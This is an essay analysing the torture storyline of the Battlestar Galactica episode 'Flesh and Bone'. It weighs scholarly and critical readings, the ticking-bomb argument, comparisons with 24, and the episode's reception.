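Moore and the other writers tried not to give a verdict on torture. When Solove asked whether they had wanted to make a point about its effectiveness, Moore said they had tried to avoid that. He wanted to put viewers in the room and make them uncomfortable. They would start on Starbuck's side, because a nuclear bomb in the fleet is frightening, then see blood run from Leoben's mouth and wonder whose side they were on. He didn't think a television writer should claim to have "the answer to torture in 44 minutes or less".

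Many people have found a verdict on torture anyway. Ip and Pinedo, who have written the fullest scholarly accounts of torture in the series, both see a case against the practice. Martin Anderson, a critic at Den of Geek, saw an endorsement of it and stopped watching.

### Abu Ghraib and the gloves

Moore has acknowledged the influence of Abu Ghraib, where photographs showed American soldiers humiliating and hurting Iraqi prisoners. He told Solove and colleagues he was struck that Americans in those years were debating torture at all, for the first time in his experience. He felt that merely putting torture on screen would touch on what was happening in the country.

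Pinedo thinks that Starbuck's line "Now the gloves come off", an echo of the former CIA official Cofer Black, ties the episode to Abu Ghraib. The line points more directly to the CIA, whose prisoners were senior al-Qaeda members suspected of knowing about future attacks. The agency's director admitted in 2008 that it had waterboarded three of them. Starbuck also uses water on a prisoner who she thinks knows about an attack. The writers gave her a much better excuse than the soldiers at Abu Ghraib had. Ip quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who says that the torture there had nothing to do with ticking bombs and was meant to soften up detainees for questioning about Iraqi insurgents.

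The guards have already bloodied Leoben by the time she says the line about the gloves, so it is hard to see what restraint there had been before it.

### What the ticking-bomb scenario assumes

Jeremy Bentham constructed a version of the ticking-bomb scenario in the early nineteenth century. After September 2001, the law professor Alan Dershowitz used it to argue that judges should be able to issue warrants for torture, and government lawyers put versions of it into their memos on interrogation. It is persuasive because it seems to have only one right answer. Ip, following the philosopher David Luban, replies that it gets that answer by taking four things for granted:

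- The interrogator knows that a disaster is about to happen.
- The prisoner is the right person and knows how to stop it.
- Torture will make him tell the truth, and nothing else will.
- The decision is a one-off, with no effect on how anyone behaves later.

Starbuck doesn't know that there is a bomb. Her only evidence is the word of a prisoner whom Adama has warned her not to trust. The prisoner is certainly a Cylon, but nobody has planned an explosion, so he can't tell her how to stop one.

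Ip uses real cases to test the claim that torture works. Dershowitz's main example is Abdul Hakim Murad, whom police in the Philippines tortured for 67 days in 1995. According to Ip, Murad talked only when new interrogators pretended to be Israeli agents who would take him to Israel, and the police already had the same plots from his computer. After FBI agents built a rapport with Ibn al-Sheikh al-Libi, an al-Qaeda prisoner, he told them about a plan to attack an American embassy. The CIA then sent him to Egypt, where, after being tortured, he said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons. The American government used this claim to justify invading Iraq, and he later withdrew it. By contrast, a kidnapper in Frankfurt revealed where a child was after police threatened him with pain, although the child was already dead. Ip concedes that it is difficult to argue that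 torture never works.

### Does torture fail in "Flesh and Bone"?

Ip thinks the episode plainly condemns torture. Leoben gives up nothing useful under torture, and he admits the hoax only after Roslin has stopped the torture. The blogger at Galactica FTL points out that Roslin gets the information in about five minutes, after Starbuck has failed for hours.

But there was no warhead to locate, so torture could at most have made Leoben admit that. He withheld it for eight hours, so Ip is right that Starbuck's method failed to get the truth. However, if Leoben had said under torture that there was no bomb, Starbuck would have had little reason to believe him, because a real bomber would say the same. Roslin couldn't check his answer either, but she believed him.

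It is also unclear why Leoben tells Roslin the truth. Her offer of a truce may have been enough. But his deadline had almost arrived, so he had little to lose by giving up the lie. A defender of torture could add that Starbuck had worn him down before Roslin arrived. One reader of Billie Doux's review on Doux Reviews calls the two women "an ultimate good-cop, bad-cop duo". The same argument could be made about Murad, whose new interrogators arrived after two months of torture. Comparing Roslin's five minutes with Starbuck's eight hours doesn't show which explanation is right.

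Leoben does reveal some things under torture. He talks a great deal, though not about the bomb, and his prediction about Kobol is correct. This does little to support the case for torture, because Starbuck hadn't asked about Kobol, Leoben seems to want to tell her, and the fleet finds the planet without acting on what he said.

Pinedo's argument is better because it doesn't depend on what made Leoben confess. She observes that the bomb in this episode is a fiction, like the scenario defenders of torture rely on. She also says that if Leoben had been telling the truth, torture would have changed nothing and the bomb would have gone off. That is a guess, because a Leoben who had really hidden a warhead would have had different things to protect and might have talked.

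The episode is better evidence about acting on an unverified threat than about whether torture works. When Leoben claims there is a warhead in the fleet, Adama has every ship searched for radiation, which would find a real warhead and does little harm if there isn't one. Starbuck has Leoben tortured, which does terrible harm if there is no warhead. The ticking-bomb scenario hides this difference because it assumes the bomb exists.

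Starbuck's defender can say that even a small chance of losing thousands of people is too much to risk. That is a reasonable argument for searching the fleet, but it would also justify torturing almost any enemy prisoner, because there is a small chance that he knows something terrible. Even a prisoner's boast, or a rumour about him, would be sufficient grounds for torture.

### The comparison with *24*

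Both scholars compare the series to *24*, the Fox thriller that began in November 2001. Each season follows Jack Bauer, a counterterrorism agent, through one day as an on-screen clock counts down the hours. Ip cites a count of 67 torture scenes in the first five seasons. In the second season, Bauer stages the execution of a terrorist's son and makes the terrorist watch over a video link. The man believes the execution is real and reveals where a nuclear bomb is.

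Pinedo notes that *24* also shows events from the terrorists' side, so viewers know the threat is real and usually know that Bauer has the right man. In "Flesh and Bone", viewers, like Starbuck, have only Leoben's word that there is a warhead. If the episode had opened with a shot of him hiding one, viewers would have judged the same interrogation very differently.

The makers of *24* knew that their premise was unrealistic. Robert Cochran, one of its creators, said that ticking bombs rarely or never occur in real life, "But on our show it happens every week." Another producer, Jon Cassar, said that real interrogation takes five or six days, but the programme is set in a single day. The people Bauer hurts also recover remarkably well. He gives one man electric shocks with wires from a lamp, and within hours the man helps him and is shot protecting him.

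In *24*, Bauer suffers for what he does, and at the end of one season he weeps alone in his car. Pinedo objects that his distress makes the torture easier for viewers to accept, because he feels bad on their behalf. Starbuck's prayer could have the same effect. It shows that she has a conscience, but she prays only after Leoben is dead, when she can no longer help him. However, Bauer feels guilty about torture that saved a city, whereas Starbuck has saved nobody, so viewers can't justify what she did by its results.

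### The *Pegasus* episodes

Ip's other main argument is that torture spreads, and most of his evidence comes from the second season, when *Galactica* meets another surviving warship, the *Pegasus*. Its commander, Admiral Helena Cain, has a Cylon prisoner called Gina, the same model as Six. Gina had worked on the ship under a false identity and helped the Cylons attack it. In a later film, *Razor*, Cain orders Lieutenant Thorne to use pain, fear and shame on her, and tells him, "Be as creative as you feel you need to be." Thorne and other crew members beat and rape her without learning anything.

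Baltar instead brings Gina food, has her chains removed and talks to her. She eventually tells him that a mysterious Cylon vessel is a resurrection ship, which lets Cylons download when they are far from home. *Galactica*'s crew has treated its own prisoner, Athena, decently, and she has given useful information and saved the ship from a computer virus. Neither case involves a ticking bomb. Ip thinks this is closer to the position of America's most valuable detainees, who had general knowledge of al-Qaeda. He sees the contrast between Adama's humane treatment of his prisoner and Cain's use of torture as a reflection of the disagreement between the FBI and the CIA over how to question terrorist suspects.

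The contrast is strong, but less clear-cut than Ip makes it. Gina tells Baltar about the ship because she wants to die and can't while it exists. Pinedo attributes that wish to what the crew did to her. If Pinedo is right, Baltar's kindness worked partly because of the harm Thorne had done. Athena had left the Cylons for Helo before she was imprisoned on *Galactica*, so she wasn't a typical enemy either.

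Thorne then attacks Athena. Helo and *Galactica*'s deck chief, Galen Tyrol, accidentally kill him while stopping the rape, and Cain sentences them to death. While they wait in a cell, members of Cain's crew tie them up and beat them with soap wrapped in a towel, which is very painful but leaves no marks. Cain's deputy, Colonel Fisk, stops the beating and scolds the attackers for treating two officers "like they were Cylons". He also says that nobody can rape a machine, an uglier version of Starbuck's excuse for torturing Leoben.

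Ip takes the beating as an example of how torture spreads. He finds the same pattern after 2001, when interrogators at Guantanamo and then in Iraq adopted methods that the CIA had used on a few prisoners. The *Pegasus* crew's abuse does spread from Gina to Athena, and then to two humans who defended Athena. But it doesn't spread from Leoben's interrogation, because Cain had ordered Gina's torture before the two ships met.

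The third season has better evidence about the humans, Starbuck's side. Roslin and Adama want to know what Baltar learned from the Cylons while he headed a puppet government for them. His captors keep him from sleeping. Roslin pretends to order him put out of an airlock, whereas the order against Leoben was real. Adama has him drugged with a hallucinogen until the ship's doctor stops it. None of this works, and Ip acknowledges that the gentler plan that follows, in which Baltar's former aide pretends to be his friend, also fails.

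These episodes support Ip's view of the series as a whole. They are weaker evidence about "Flesh and Bone", which viewers saw months before the *Pegasus* appeared. Ip also accepts that the series is deliberately ambiguous. He thinks ambiguity is itself a criticism when the other side claims to be certain, and it may have worked that way for viewers used to *24*. That doesn't mean Moore secretly had a message. But he and his colleagues chose a plot in which the torture achieves nothing, which counts against torture whether or not any character objects to it.

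### Does showing torture endorse it?

In "When Good Guys Torture", Anderson argued that the interrogation amounted to an endorsement of violent coercion, according to a colleague who replied on Den of Geek in March 2008. The colleague wrote that bad behaviour doesn't become good because a hero does it, at least in a series that doesn't divide its characters neatly into heroes and villains. The colleague thought *Star Trek* might be different. Later episodes also return to the interrogation and question it, as when Athena confronts President Roslin and asks whether Roslin is going to throw her out of the airlock.

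However, that example is about the execution, and it illustrates a change in how humans see Cylons. Someone could decide that Cylons are people and still think it right to torture people when a bomb is ticking. To accept the reply, Anderson would also have to judge one episode by others he had decided not to watch.

"Flesh and Bone" itself gives Anderson some support. Nobody in it says torture is wrong in principle. Roslin's main complaint is that Starbuck got no information from it. Starbuck pleads against Leoben's execution but never says she regrets using the bucket, and she keeps her job. Moore expected some viewers on the right to think she was justified in doing whatever she had to do, and his refusal to give a verdict leaves them free to think so.

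Even so, it is too strong to call the episode an endorsement. *24* endorses torture by showing Bauer save lives with it. Starbuck gets nothing she wanted from hurting Leoben, and by the end she is less sure of her excuse than when she began.

Anderson wasn't alone in refusing to watch. The novelist Karen Joy Fowler avoided the whole series because it had too much torture, according to Gizmodo's *Do We Need Graphic Torture in Our Dystopias?* The column defends such scenes as "emotional realism" that makes the characters' situation hard to forget. It dismisses the worry that they make viewers more tolerant of real torture, citing a professor who said that if people always did what the media told them, every advertisement would work. But an advertisement can succeed without persuading most of the people who see it. Ip reports that in 2006 Patrick Finnegan, a general and dean at the West Point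 military academy, told the makers of *24* that the programme was making it harder to teach cadets to respect the law. Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at Guantanamo, said that the show's hero, Jack Bauer, "gave people lots of ideas". Ip found no comparable influence for *Battlestar Galactica*. It had a much smaller audience, and Leoben's interrogation would mainly teach an interrogator that torture might be a waste of time.

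Conservative viewers didn't all read the episode as Moore predicted. A 2018 article in The Federalist, a conservative magazine, called what Starbuck does "enhanced interrogation", a phrase that Ip lists among the euphemisms for torture. The article compares Leoben with top al-Qaeda operatives and doesn't mention Abu Ghraib. This comparison likens Starbuck to the interrogators who had the best excuse, and it fits the plot rather well. But the article doesn't defend her, and says only that the episode alludes to the moral and practical issues.

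In Slant Magazine's *Wrong Is Right*, the critic Andrew Johnston described the series as "political jiu-jitsu" that forces liberals to agree with conservatives and vice versa. Johnston, who is on the left, was impressed when it worked on him and found the episodes aimed at conservatives obvious. He doesn't discuss Leoben, but "Flesh and Bone" tries something similar within a single story. It gives liberal viewers a reason to want answers about the bomb, even as the use of the bucket gives conservative viewers a reason to want Starbuck to stop.

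### Reviews and later standing

Epsicokhan gave the episode three and a half stars out of four in 2005. He compared its interrogation with those in *Homicide*, a police drama famous for them, though he didn't think it equalled the best. He admired how Sackhoff gradually changes from a hard interrogator to someone surprisingly vulnerable, and noticed that Roslin moves the other way, from frightened dreamer to executioner. Roslin's order to kill a prisoner without a hearing troubled him, and he credited the writers with not giving easy answers. He also called the scene in which Baltar decides what to tell Boomer about her blood test, which is unrelated to Leoben, a "mini-masterpiece".

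Doux gave the episode three stars out of four and called it "Confusing, but good." Doux thought Starbuck was an odd choice of interrogator until considering the rest of the cast.

Den of Geek's reviewer found the episode uncomfortable, which might have pleased Moore, and didn't particularly enjoy it. The reviewer had recently seen Batman interrogate the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and had little left to say on the subject, but suspected that the episode would prove pivotal for Starbuck and Roslin.

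Rewatching the episode has changed opinions in both directions. The blogger at Galactica FTL had disliked it for years because of the torture, Sackhoff's acting and Starbuck's incompetence as an interrogator. After several more viewings in 2009, the blogger's opinion turned "180 degrees", mainly because the conversations between Starbuck and Leoben were so interesting, though the doubts about Starbuck's competence remained. The A.V. Club's critic, reviewing the episode together with the next one, called it "perfectly fine" but "a little clunky". The critic found that the prophecies lose much of their appeal once the viewer knows where they lead, and that they make the story too specific to these three characters to reveal much about anyone else. The critic also wrote that torture always involves denying that the victim is human, and that with a Cylon the torturer is technically correct.

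Snellgrove, in *Real-Life War Crimes Nearly Doomed A Classic Battlestar Galactica Episode*, goes further than most, calling the episode a classic and a mirror held up to people who approved of torture at Guantanamo. He may be right about its effect, but he says the producers intended it, which Moore denies. His title also exaggerates the dispute with the network, since Eick describes a serious argument over drafts but doesn't say the episode almost wasn't made.

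The fan-edited Battlestar Wiki lists a Nielsen rating of 2.5 for the American broadcast. Even if the figure is right, it measures how many households watched, not what they thought of the episode.

The series is more highly regarded than this episode. *Battlestar Galactica* won a Peabody Award, and *Time* called it an allegory of the war on terror. In The Walrus' *I Have Watched Battlestar Galactica Every Year for Nineteen Years*, a writer recalls discovering the show while the news was full of Guantanamo and Abu Ghraib. The writer felt that *24* and *Lost* seemed to sanction torture, and that even *The Sopranos* and *The Wire* never really challenged what America was doing, but *Battlestar Galactica* did.
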